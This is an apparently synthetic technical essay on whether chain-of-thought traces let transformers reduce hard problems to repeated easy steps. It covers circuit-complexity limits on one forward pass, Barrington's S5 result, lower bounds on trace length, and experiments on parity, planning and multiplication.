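# Chain of thought as a way to reduce hard problems to repeated easy steps

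## The argument that hard instances reduce to repeated easy steps

A large language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write a trace, which is a series of intermediate steps. Researchers also call a trace a chain of thought or a scratchpad, though "scratchpad" mostly refers to fixed formats used in training. Traces make models considerably more accurate on arithmetic and symbolic problems. One popular explanation is that many hard problems consist of an easy step repeated many times, so a model that has learned the step from easy problems could solve a hard one by writing out the step as many times as needed.

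If that is right, people could train models on short problems, which they can check, and get correct behaviour on long ones, which they often can't check.

### Tokens, layers and passes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer brings information from earlier positions in the text into each position and then transforms the result. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one. A forward pass is a single run of the input through all the layers, which produces one token.

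Layers run in order, since layer 12 needs the output of layer 11. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can depend on one another within a pass. A longer input gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) say that extra input makes the computation wider, and that only producing a token and feeding it back in makes it deeper. Language models normally generate text this way, adding each new token to the text so far and using the whole text as input to the next pass. A model that writes 40 tokens runs 40 passes in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens produced before it.

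In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated by hand an upper bound on the depth of one pass through Gemma 3, a family of Google models. Depth here is the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between the input tokens and the output token. At maximum input length, the bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. For the smallest model, the formula is 4,370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input length adds eight operations. The bound is in the thousands, but it hardly grows as the problem gets longer, which is what matters for the argument.

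Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a similar measure to open-weight models and found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over the years. Outsiders can't compute depth for closed models, but the paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including its 2026 flagship GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some designs would escape the limit on depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, and a latent-reasoning model passes its internal numbers forward in place of words. In both, depth grows with the number of repetitions, and the model produces no readable text in between.

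### States, steps and the parity task

Many multi-step problems have the same skeleton. There is a state, meaning the information that must survive from one step to the next for the rest of the computation to come out right. And there is a step function, a rule that takes the current state and the next piece of input and returns the next state:

$$s(t+1) = f(s(t),\, x(t+1))$$

Here s(0) is the starting state and x(1), x(2), … are the pieces of input in order. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) define the length of a problem as the number of transitions an initial state goes through. An easy instance of a task needs few applications of f and a hard instance needs many. The researchers think this framing applies to tasks ranging from running code to proving theorems and even summarizing novels. It plainly fits running code, but it is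 much less clear what f would be for summarizing novels.

The standard small example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The string 1101 contains three, so the answer is 1, for odd. A model that answers directly reads the four bits and has to output 1 in the next pass, doing all the counting inside its layers. A model that uses a trace goes left to right and, after each bit, writes the parity of the bits read so far. It starts from state 0, keeps the state when the next bit is 0 and flips it when the next bit is 1.

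| Bit read | State before | State written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trace is 1, 0, 0, 1, and its last entry is the answer. Anil and colleagues used this format in their experiments, where the string 11011011 has the trace 10010010.

There are 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 bits, about 1.1 trillion, and a model that answers directly has to get the right output for any of them without intermediate steps. The step function has only four cases (two states times two bit values). The string 1101 covers three of them, and the string 10 covers the fourth, where the state is 1 and the bit is 0. These six labelled bits therefore contain the entire rule, and solving the 40-bit string step by step means applying it 40 times.

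Language models fit this picture unusually well because they use the same weights at every pass. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a next-token generator that is applied to a string, appends its output, and repeats the process T times. They call this reuse of the same generator at every step time invariance. The learner needs to learn only one rule, regardless of how many steps it will later run. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that a fixed predictor can therefore carry out computations of varying length.

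The parity example makes the argument look stronger than it is. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a transformer of fixed depth can in principle compute parity without a trace, so parity doesn't show that a single pass is too shallow. The serious candidates for problems beyond one pass involve tracking rearrangements of objects, which most complexity theorists believe lie outside the circuit class that bounds a single pass. Parity is used here only to illustrate the structure of the argument.

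Steps can also differ between short and long instances because the model has to find the inputs to each step. The function f receives only the current state and the next bit, but a model receives the whole text, all 40 bits plus the trace so far, and must find the latest state and the matching bit before it can combine them. Finding the 37th bit of 40 is a different search from finding the third bit of four, even though the model then applies the same rule. Length generalization means performing correctly on instances longer than any in training, and training on short instances doesn't guarantee it. Anil and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on short parity traces did badly on longer strings.

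### Why this matters for supervision

Training needs a signal about which outputs are right, and for hard problems that signal is expensive and often wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites a finding that PhD holders and PhD students can err on as many as 40% of some specialist problems with objective answers. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people can give poor feedback on examples that are hard to evaluate, even with perfect information and extended time. Long examples are also scarce. Anil and colleagues plotted the lengths of formal proofs in one public archive and of solutions in a mathematics dataset, and in both the number of examples falls quickly as length increases.

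People have labels they trust mostly for short instances, but they want models to solve long ones. According to the repeated-step argument, a model trained on short instances with every intermediate state labelled can learn the step and keep applying it to instances too long for anyone to label.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) states the broader aim as getting models to excel on hard tasks where human supervision may not be available. It distinguishes this from weak-to-strong generalization, where people may be able to supervise the hard tasks, but only unreliably. However, "hard" can mean several things in this literature. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* compares, among other things, third-grade questions with college questions, and college physics does not consist of third-grade science steps repeated many times. Success there is encouraging for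 supervision in general, but it is weak evidence that a model has learned a step and is repeating it.

A related idea is to break a hard task into subtasks that people can judge, then combine the judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses such schemes for research done by AI systems and says it is unclear whether they work on research tasks with no clear standard of success. Parity, by contrast, has one rule, a one-bit state and a correct answer that a few lines of code can compute for an input of any length. Experimenters like it because they can withhold the labels for all long inputs during training and still grade the answers to those inputs afterwards, which nobody can do for the hard tasks that motivate this research.

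### Seven premises

Getting from "the model handles short instances" to "the model handles long ones by writing more steps" takes seven premises.

1. One forward pass performs a bounded number of dependent operations. This is why the trace has a job to do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, supply much of the theory, comparing transformers that answer at once with transformers that write intermediate tokens first. Not every formal bound bites in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) examines one that takes hold only at input lengths no physical machine could reach, while still treating the bottleneck itself as real.

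2. The hard instance needs the same step as the easy one, more often. Parity satisfies this by construction. A long proof that turns on a kind of lemma no short proof ever uses does not, and more repetitions of the old step won't produce the lemma.

3. The model can learn the step from easy instances. That some setting of the weights computes f is no guarantee that training finds it. Labelled traces help, because, as *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) observes, they give the learner the internal computations both as inputs and as labels. With final answers alone, the model has to guess the steps, and it may settle on some other rule that happens to fit every short string.

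4. The learned step stays correct on the states and contexts that harder instances produce. Parity has the same two states at any length, so only the context changes. In a running sum the states change too, since the total can grow past anything in training. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested a related case, transformers that reapply the same layers internally, without a written trace. Repetition alone was not enough. Spelling each operation out over several tokens, or using a fixed signal for each token's absolute position, could severely limit how far the models extrapolated.

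5. The trace carries the state forward intact. For parity this means one bit, and it is always the last thing written. A program with twenty variables has a far larger state. If the trace leaves out a variable that matters later, the model has to reconstruct it from the input or guess.

6. Step errors stay rare, or the model corrects them. One wrong bit in a parity trace makes every later state wrong, at least until a second slip happens to flip it back. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, use a measure under which a single incorrect token makes the whole chain count as a failure. That is stricter than marking the final answer, since a parity trace with exactly two slips ends on the right bit.

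7. The trace runs as long as the instance needs and then stops. A model that writes 30 correct states for a 40-bit string and then answers has made no false step. It has given the parity of the first 30 bits. Joshi and colleagues fix the number of steps in advance for simplicity, which is reasonable for their purposes and assumes this difficulty away.

The conclusion needs all seven premises, but proving the first does not establish the other six. The first concerns why a trace might be necessary on long instances, while the others concern whether a trace would be sufficient. He et al. prove that erasing the trace limits any transformer, however it was trained, to what a shallow computation can achieve. The theorem does not establish whether a particular model will write a correct trace. Huang et al. illustrate the gap even more clearly by studying one small transformer design, with the same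 bounded depth throughout, on two families of state-tracking tasks. The first premise holds equally for both families, but the learned trace extends to much longer problems on one and only to a constant multiple of the trained length on the other.

People do infer the conclusion directly from the first premise, especially in informal discussion. The forum post *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) starts from a comment that cites results on what transformers can express with a trace, plus some results on learning, to argue that a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher is quite likely possible with a relatively weak forward pass. That may be true, but the comment doesn't address unfamiliar states, accumulating errors or traces that end too soon, all of which could easily occur in a research project.

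The same post claims that a single forward pass cannot compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. This is wrong, since a tiny network with one hidden layer can compute it. If the claim were true, the post's argument would fail, because each parity step is the XOR of the current state and the next bit, and writing out forty steps wouldn't help if a single pass couldn't compute one.

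## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute, and what written steps add

According to the first premise, one forward pass performs a bounded number of dependent operations. This limit alone doesn't prove that any particular problem is unsolvable in one pass, because a problem that people solve in many steps can also have a shallow solution, as parity does. To find out which problems need more depth than a transformer has, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, whose limits they have studied for decades.

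### Circuit size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists study how fast size and depth grow with n.

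Three classes of problems matter for transformers. In all three, size may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n).

- AC0: the depth stays constant as n grows, and the gates are AND, OR and NOT. AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1: AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, and a depth that may grow in proportion to log n.

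Every AC0 problem is in TC0, and every TC0 problem is in NC1. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, so TC0 is larger than AC0. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0, or even ruled out that TC0 circuits can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Majority gates make counting easy. With some of its inputs set to constants, a majority gate can test whether a string contains at least k ones, for any chosen k. To compute parity, a circuit runs this test for every k at once and then checks whether, for some odd k, the string has at least k ones but not k + 1. The depth doesn't grow with the length of the string, so parity is in TC0, though it is not in AC0.

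### Why one pass stays within TC0

The usual proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, then joins the circuits of successive layers. Every operation has a circuit of constant depth, and the number of layers doesn't change with the input, so the whole pass has constant depth. Attention, which brings in information from other positions, averages numbers from up to n positions. This averaging requires majority gates, so the pass is in TC0.

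The proof depends on how many bits the model uses for each number. Unlimited precision would make transformers much more powerful, but theorists mostly regard it as unrealistic. They usually allow a number of bits proportional to log n, just enough to store a position or a count. With a fixed number of bits, the model can compute even less. Li and colleagues, who round after every addition as real hardware does, proved that such a model can compute only functions in AC0, so it cannot compute parity on strings of unlimited length. They give the example of Meta's open model Llama 2, whose 16-bit number format has nothing between 256 and 258, so it can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. Li and colleagues' own small 16-bit models nonetheless did well at adding numbers modulo 2, which is parity, with only a single layer. They attribute this to the strings being short enough for 16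 bits to behave like log n bits.

### The S5 task and Barrington's theorem

For a problem that probably lies outside TC0, take five objects and keep rearranging them. Write each rearrangement as a list of five place numbers, where (2 3 1 4 5) means that place 1 receives the object now in place 2, place 2 the object now in place 3, place 3 the object now in place 1, and the last two places keep theirs. Starting from A B C D E, three rearrangements work out like this:

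| Rearrangement | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| (2 3 1 4 5) | A B C D E | B C A D E |
| (1 2 4 5 3) | B C A D E | B C D E A |
| (5 1 2 3 4) | B C D E A | A B C D E |

The objects end up where they started. Swapping the first two rearrangements gives C B D A E instead. Unlike in parity, the order of the input matters, so counting how often each rearrangement occurs won't give the answer. The S5 task is to find the final order of the objects after a list of rearrangements of any length, or, in its yes-or-no form, to decide whether they return to their starting order. The step function is still small, since 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements make 14,400 cases.

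A circuit for this task can have depth less than n because it can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, all at the same time. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one. A list of n takes about log₂n rounds, which puts the task in NC1.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is also among the hardest problems in NC1, because every NC1 problem translates into a list of rearrangements. The main step is to build an AND gate, which the rearrangements in the table are enough to do. Call (2 3 1 4 5) P and (1 2 4 5 3) Q, and let P′ and Q′ undo them. Applying P, Q, P′, Q′ in that order turns A B C D E into D B A C E. If either P and P′ or Q and Q′ are missing, the remaining two cancel and nothing changes. So if P and P′ are included only when one bit is 1, and Q and Q′ only when another bit is 1, the objects move exactly when both bits are 1. The combined move sends three objects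 round in a cycle, as P and Q do, so after the places are relabelled it can serve as an input to another gate of the same kind. A NOT gate takes one extra rearrangement.

Each AND gate makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of roughly 4ᵈ rearrangements. When d is proportional to log n, that length is polynomial in n. Barrington needed five objects because with four or fewer, sequences nested this way eventually cancel out regardless of the bits' values.

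A TC0 circuit family for the S5 task would therefore solve every NC1 problem, so the two classes would be equal. Hence, unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer of fixed depth with log n bits of precision cannot solve the task for every input length in one pass. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but after decades no one has proved it.

Even if the conjecture is true, the result doesn't establish a length at which a particular model must fail. The depth required by the pairing method grows slowly, since twenty rounds cover more than a million rearrangements. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses a similar tree to construct transformers that recognize any regular language without a trace, provided that depth and width grow with the logarithm of the input length. Regular languages are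 problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading from left to right, such as the yes-or-no form of the S5 task. A production model with many layers might in principle compose long lists in a single pass. The theorem is also a worst-case result, which rules out a model that is right on every list but doesn't by itself establish how many lists a shallow model would get wrong.

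### One gate per token

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do deeper computations than its fixed number of layers would otherwise allow. Li and colleagues prove that if circuits of size T solve a problem, for any T that grows polynomially with the input length, then a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant precision can solve it by writing on the order of T tokens. This holds however deep the circuits are.

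In the construction, each token of the trace is the value of one gate. Take a circuit with input bits x₁ and x₂, where gate 3 computes NOT x₁ and gate 4 combines x₂ and gate 3 with AND. On the input 01, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer. To produce each token, the model needs the type of the next gate and the locations of that gate's inputs. The construction stores both in the positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. Attention fetches the gate's input bits from the original input or from the trace, and the rest of the network computes the gate. The next pass reads the new token as if it were part of the input and can use all the layers again.

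The S5 task needs a fixed amount of circuitry per rearrangement, so a trace proportional to the length of the list is enough.

This theorem supports the first premise better than it supports the whole argument. The positional encoding contains a complete wiring diagram, so every position in the trace has its own instruction, and a longer input gets a new diagram and a different model. The theorem could hold at lengths 20 and 40 with two sets of weights that have nothing useful in common. The repeated-step argument, however, requires one rule that works at every position.

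Li and colleagues also trained small transformers of various depths on three tasks that theorists believe to be serial. The first was composing rearrangements of five objects. The second was iterated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. (Starting from 3 with the prime 11, the values run 9, 4, 5.) The third was the circuit value problem, in which the model reads the description of a circuit and computes its output.

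A trace gives the learner more labels as well as more passes, and the labels alone might explain the gain. As a control, some models received the intermediate results as training targets at the matching input positions but could not read them back. These models did worse than the models with a trace on all three tasks, and the gap was largest at small depths. On the rearrangement task, models without a trace mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one number out of five. With a trace, models succeeded on all three tasks once they had more than a small number of layers, and for iterated squaring one layer is enough to express the solution. Without a trace, models needed great depth or failed altogether.

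That is what the theory predicts, but when a model fails to learn a task in a million training steps, some other setting of its weights might still solve it. The squaring task was also easier than the one in the cryptographers' conjecture. The experiment used remainders modulo single primes below 1,000, while the conjecture concerns remainders modulo a product of two suitable primes. On addition modulo 7, shallow models without a trace did well at moderate lengths, but models with a trace did much better on long inputs. Because this task is in TC0, a limit on expressivity does not explain that gain.

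### From logarithmic to polynomial numbers of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal have a construction that comes closer to the repeated-step argument. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Each token of the trace records one step of the machine. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find where the head is, looks for the most recent step at which the head was in that place, and reads off the symbol written then. The same weights and the same table serve throughout. What becomes possible depends on the number of steps:

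| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About log n | No known reasoning problem that was out of reach before |
| About n | Every regular language, and so the S5 task |
| About n² | Whether a path leads from one point of a directed network to another |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

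In the row for log n steps, a model of limited precision stays inside the class it started in, even though each step adds depth. Li and colleagues show this by counting the possible traces. A trace of ten binary tokens, for example, has only 1,024 possible versions, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With n steps there are 2ⁿ versions, which is too many to check this way.

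There is also an upper limit on what a trace can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal show that an ordinary computer can reproduce a trace of n steps in time n², up to logarithmic factors, so a trace of that length can't solve any problem that takes longer than that.

These constructions have unusual requirements. Attention must be split equally among the best-matching positions and ignore all others, a position must not attend to itself, and precision must grow with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein object that converting such models to the softmax attention of real transformers, which gives every position at least a little attention, would require enormous weights. They also argue that rounding can break the constructions at short lengths even with 32-bit numbers. Their own version uses softmax attention and works in a common 16-bit format for contexts up to around 10³⁸ tokens, but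 its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. In a test on Sudoku puzzles, models with long traces hardly improved when going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, but they did improve when made larger. That fits their account better than one in which precision is the limiting factor.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study two problems from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They use remainders modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve either problem at every size without written steps. When the model writes its steps in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for expressions of any length and four for systems of any size. Modulo 7, for example,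 it would rewrite (2 + 3) × 4 as 5 × 4 and then as 6. Each line carries out one operation and copies the rest, so the model must carry the whole unfinished expression from one line to the next.

The paper extends the positive result to dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by filling in a table of smaller ones. A standard example is the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. Each entry in its table depends on three earlier entries. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant size can write out such a table entry by entry and then give the answer, if the table has polynomial size and each entry depends on a fixed number of earlier entries and input tokens. To simplify the mathematics, the proof has the model output exact vectors instead of ordinary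 tokens.

They then trained models on a million examples of each of four tasks: the expressions, the equations, edit distance, and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Three-layer models with traces were almost always right at every size tested, even though the traces for five equations ran to roughly 500 tokens. Models of three, four and five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60%. Their accuracy usually rose with more layers and fell sharply with longer inputs. For the expressions and equations, this agrees with the theorems. For the other two tasks, the paper doesn't prove that such models can't answer directly, so the failures may come from training.

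### How short a trace can be

A trace of length n is enough for parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that much shorter traces cannot suffice for an idealized transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. The bounds do not depend on any unproven conjecture.

The proof fixes some of the input bits so that all the heads attend to them. Every number inside the model then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the trace is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each written token determines the whole trace, and therefore the answer, while many input bits are still free. But the parity of a string can't be determined while even one bit is free, so the trace must grow in proportion to the input. It would not be enough to argue that every bit matters and each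 head sees only one, because every bit also matters when deciding whether a string consists entirely of ones, and a single head can do that by looking for a zero.

Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for finding the median of a list, reachability in a network, and multiplication. Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires a trace whose length is at least proportional to n. The school method takes about n² steps, but they give a trace of length about n log n, which is close to the bound.

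Transformers trained on parity strings of up to 500 bits, with only every k-th state kept in the trace, succeeded as long as k was no more than about 3. A model can evidently apply the step function a few times between tokens, which shortens the trace only by a constant factor. Replacing the states with dots helped far less than writing out the states, even when there were many more dots than input bits. In the idealized model, a trace of dots for parity would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n. Extra passes help little with this task if the tokens carry no state forward.

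It is still unknown whether transformers with softmax attention could learn much shorter traces. Like the S5 result, these bounds are for the hardest inputs.

### What the theorems leave to training

Trained transformers do badly at parity on long strings unless they write a trace. Since parity is in TC0, the TC0 barrier cannot explain this. Amiri and colleagues attribute it to a difficulty in learning, following Hahn and Rofin. Flipping any single bit of a string flips its parity, and a transformer can represent a function this sensitive only with weights where small changes ruin the result. Training rarely finds such weights when the strings are long. With a trace, each step depends on only a few tokens, and the difficulty largely goes away. The many experiments in which traces improve performance on parity are therefore evidence that traces make a function easier to learn, but they provide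 little evidence about what one pass can express.

Brösamle and Eckstein also concede that their result for regular languages overestimates what transformers learn, because transformers are hard to train on such tasks. For the S5 task with a trace, however, Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leads a one-layer transformer to a correct step-by-step solution. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an NC1-complete problem. The solution also works on lists a constant factor longer than those in training, and further rounds of training on the model's own traces extend that range. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, argue that transformers with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings lose the gain beyond TC0 if their traces must stay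 correct at any length beyond the trained one.

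## Longer instances and instances that need a new step

The theorems about traces take the step function as given. The second premise is that a hard instance needs the same step function as an easy one. But an instance may be hard because it needs more applications of the step, a larger or more complicated state, or a step or plan that the model has never learned. Test results often don't separate these three sources of difficulty.

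### More steps, more state, or a missing step

Computing parity on a longer string is harder only because it takes more steps, since neither the state nor the rule grows. Chain of thought can reduce this kind of hard problem to repeated easy steps, provided the other premises hold.

In long multiplication, the state grows as well. To multiply 347 by 682, a pupil multiplies 347 by each digit of 682, which gives the partial products 694, 27,760 and 208,200, and then adds them to get 236,654. That takes nine one-digit multiplications. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400, and the pupil has to keep twenty partial products for the addition. The pupil still uses the same multiplication table but may need new addition steps. Adding three numbers column by column never produces a carry above 2, while adding twenty can produce a carry of 19. A pupil who adds the partial products one at a time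 avoids this, because the carry then never exceeds 1. So chain of thought reduces longer multiplications to repeated easy steps only if the trace divides the work into steps that stay familiar at every size and preserves the larger state without errors.

Sums of two squares give an example of the third kind. To show that 7 is not the sum of two square numbers, a model can check that no two of the squares up to 7, which are 0, 1 and 4, add up to 7. The same check works for 1,003, with 32 squares to try. But checking can't prove that no number leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 is the sum of two squares, because there are infinitely many such numbers. The proof needs the lemma that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, which means that the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2. A model that has learned only to check squares won't reach this proof by writing a longer trace,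 so the reduction to repeated easy steps doesn't cover this case.

The lemma follows from a few basic rules of inference, which the model may already know, but a model that can carry out every inference in the proof may still have no good way of choosing them. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually find this one. However, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so exhaustive search works only for very short proofs.

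### Choosing steps and carrying them out

Planning means choosing which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out and keeping the state correct. Parity needs no planning, since the next step is always to read the next bit. Blocksworld, a standard test in which a solver moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another, can need both planning and execution.

A failure on a long instance doesn't by itself show whether the model planned badly or made a mistake in carrying out the plan. Suppose that at move 14 a model picks up a block that has another block on top of it. It may have chosen a bad order of moves, or it may have chosen a good order and lost track of where the blocks were. A plan checker rejects the plan in either case. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) points out that language models don't separate planning from execution cleanly,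 as classical search algorithms do. In its Blocksworld experiments, models had trouble keeping accurate track of the blocks while carrying out their plans.

One way to separate failures of planning from failures of execution is to give the model the plan, so that only execution can fail, as Sinha and colleagues (2025) did in their experiments on long executions. Another is to inspect the trace. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMEGA* for finding the rank of a matrix, which a fixed procedure of row operations solves. They took wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and had a second model label each line of the trace as a calculation, a guess about the answer, or something else. As the matrices grew, the share of the trace spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and the share spent on guesses rose. The remaining calculations were more often correct, so worse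 arithmetic probably didn't cause the falling scores.

### Computation graphs and matched subproblems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made an influential case that models don't learn general procedures at all. It describes each problem as a computation graph, in which every intermediate value is a node and arrows show which values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carry 6, 7 × 4 = 28, the sum 28 + 6 = 34, and the answer 343. Depth means the same as for circuits, and width is roughly how many values the solver has to keep track of at once. Larger multiplications increase both, so they are hard in both of the first two ways.

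GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without special training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers, and separately on problems with full scratchpads. In both cases, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on problems with wider or deeper computation graphs. They found the same on logic puzzles and a dynamic programming task.

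To explain this, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full chain of calculations behind each intermediate value occurred in the training data. Chains from problems the model solved occurred much more often than chains from problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model matches pieces of problems from training and joins them. This is only a correlation, and common chains may also be easier. Errors in the scratchpads are a more direct sign of memorization. For four-digit by two-digit products, a size held out of training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed a scratchpad with at least one error.

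The paper also separates local errors, where a step is wrong although its inputs are right, from propagation errors, where a correct step receives a wrong input. Propagation errors were usually more common, but a single local error can cause many of them. In a parity trace of 40 bits, which requires no planning, one slip at bit 10 produces one local error and 30 propagation errors. The higher count therefore doesn't show, as the researchers inferred, that models can do single steps but fail to plan and combine them.

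### Worked examples of block stacking

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether a model can pick up a procedure from worked examples in its prompt, without further training. In their simplest Blocksworld problems, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The goal already gives the order of the blocks, so hardly any planning is necessary. The worked examples ranged from a general explanation of valid plans to one narrow method for building towers from the table. Accuracy on 261 such problems was as follows:

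| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| General explanation of valid plans | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for towers from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues say that only the narrowest examples come close to the full improvement. Their results don't support this very well, since examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem did almost as well as the narrowest ones with two models and better with the third. The finding about length is better supported. The examples showed towers of two and three blocks, the tests went up to 20, and accuracy dropped drastically as the towers got taller, whichever examples the prompt contained.

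Results were much better on a version of parity with coins. GPT-4 Turbo was perfect on up to four flips, and its accuracy did not fall below 90% until 31. The repeated-step argument predicts this kind of extension to longer instances.

The researchers also tested long bracketed expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 one-digit calculations can occur in these expressions, and every model they tried got all 118 right. Accuracy on long expressions still collapsed, so they ruled out accumulating errors as the cause and concluded that the models had not learned the procedure. However, each step in a long expression involves more than a calculation like 5 + 1. The model must also find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly, and errors in either task could accumulate in the way they ruled out.

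Both studies tested models that are now old. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created new planning tasks based on a recent planning competition and checked every solution with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-5 was about level with the conventional planners. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones, performance dropped, but Gemini remained competitive. The general claim that language models can't plan therefore no longer holds.

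Newer models still struggle with longer instances. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's puzzle study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by testing models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%, and doing well on one puzzle didn't mean doing well on others. They interpret the abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect the accuracy of real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. But accuracy can also drop abruptly without any change in how a solver reasons. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of their puzzles, each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish nine discs about 60% of the time and eleven discs about 13% of the time.

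### Training on single operations and on whole sequences

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations and another on whole sequences of operations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

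The tasks involve updating data structures such as lists, search trees and heaps. One operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. The next two might delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The problem lists the operations in order, so the model doesn't have to plan, and a wrong answer means it carried out an operation incorrectly.

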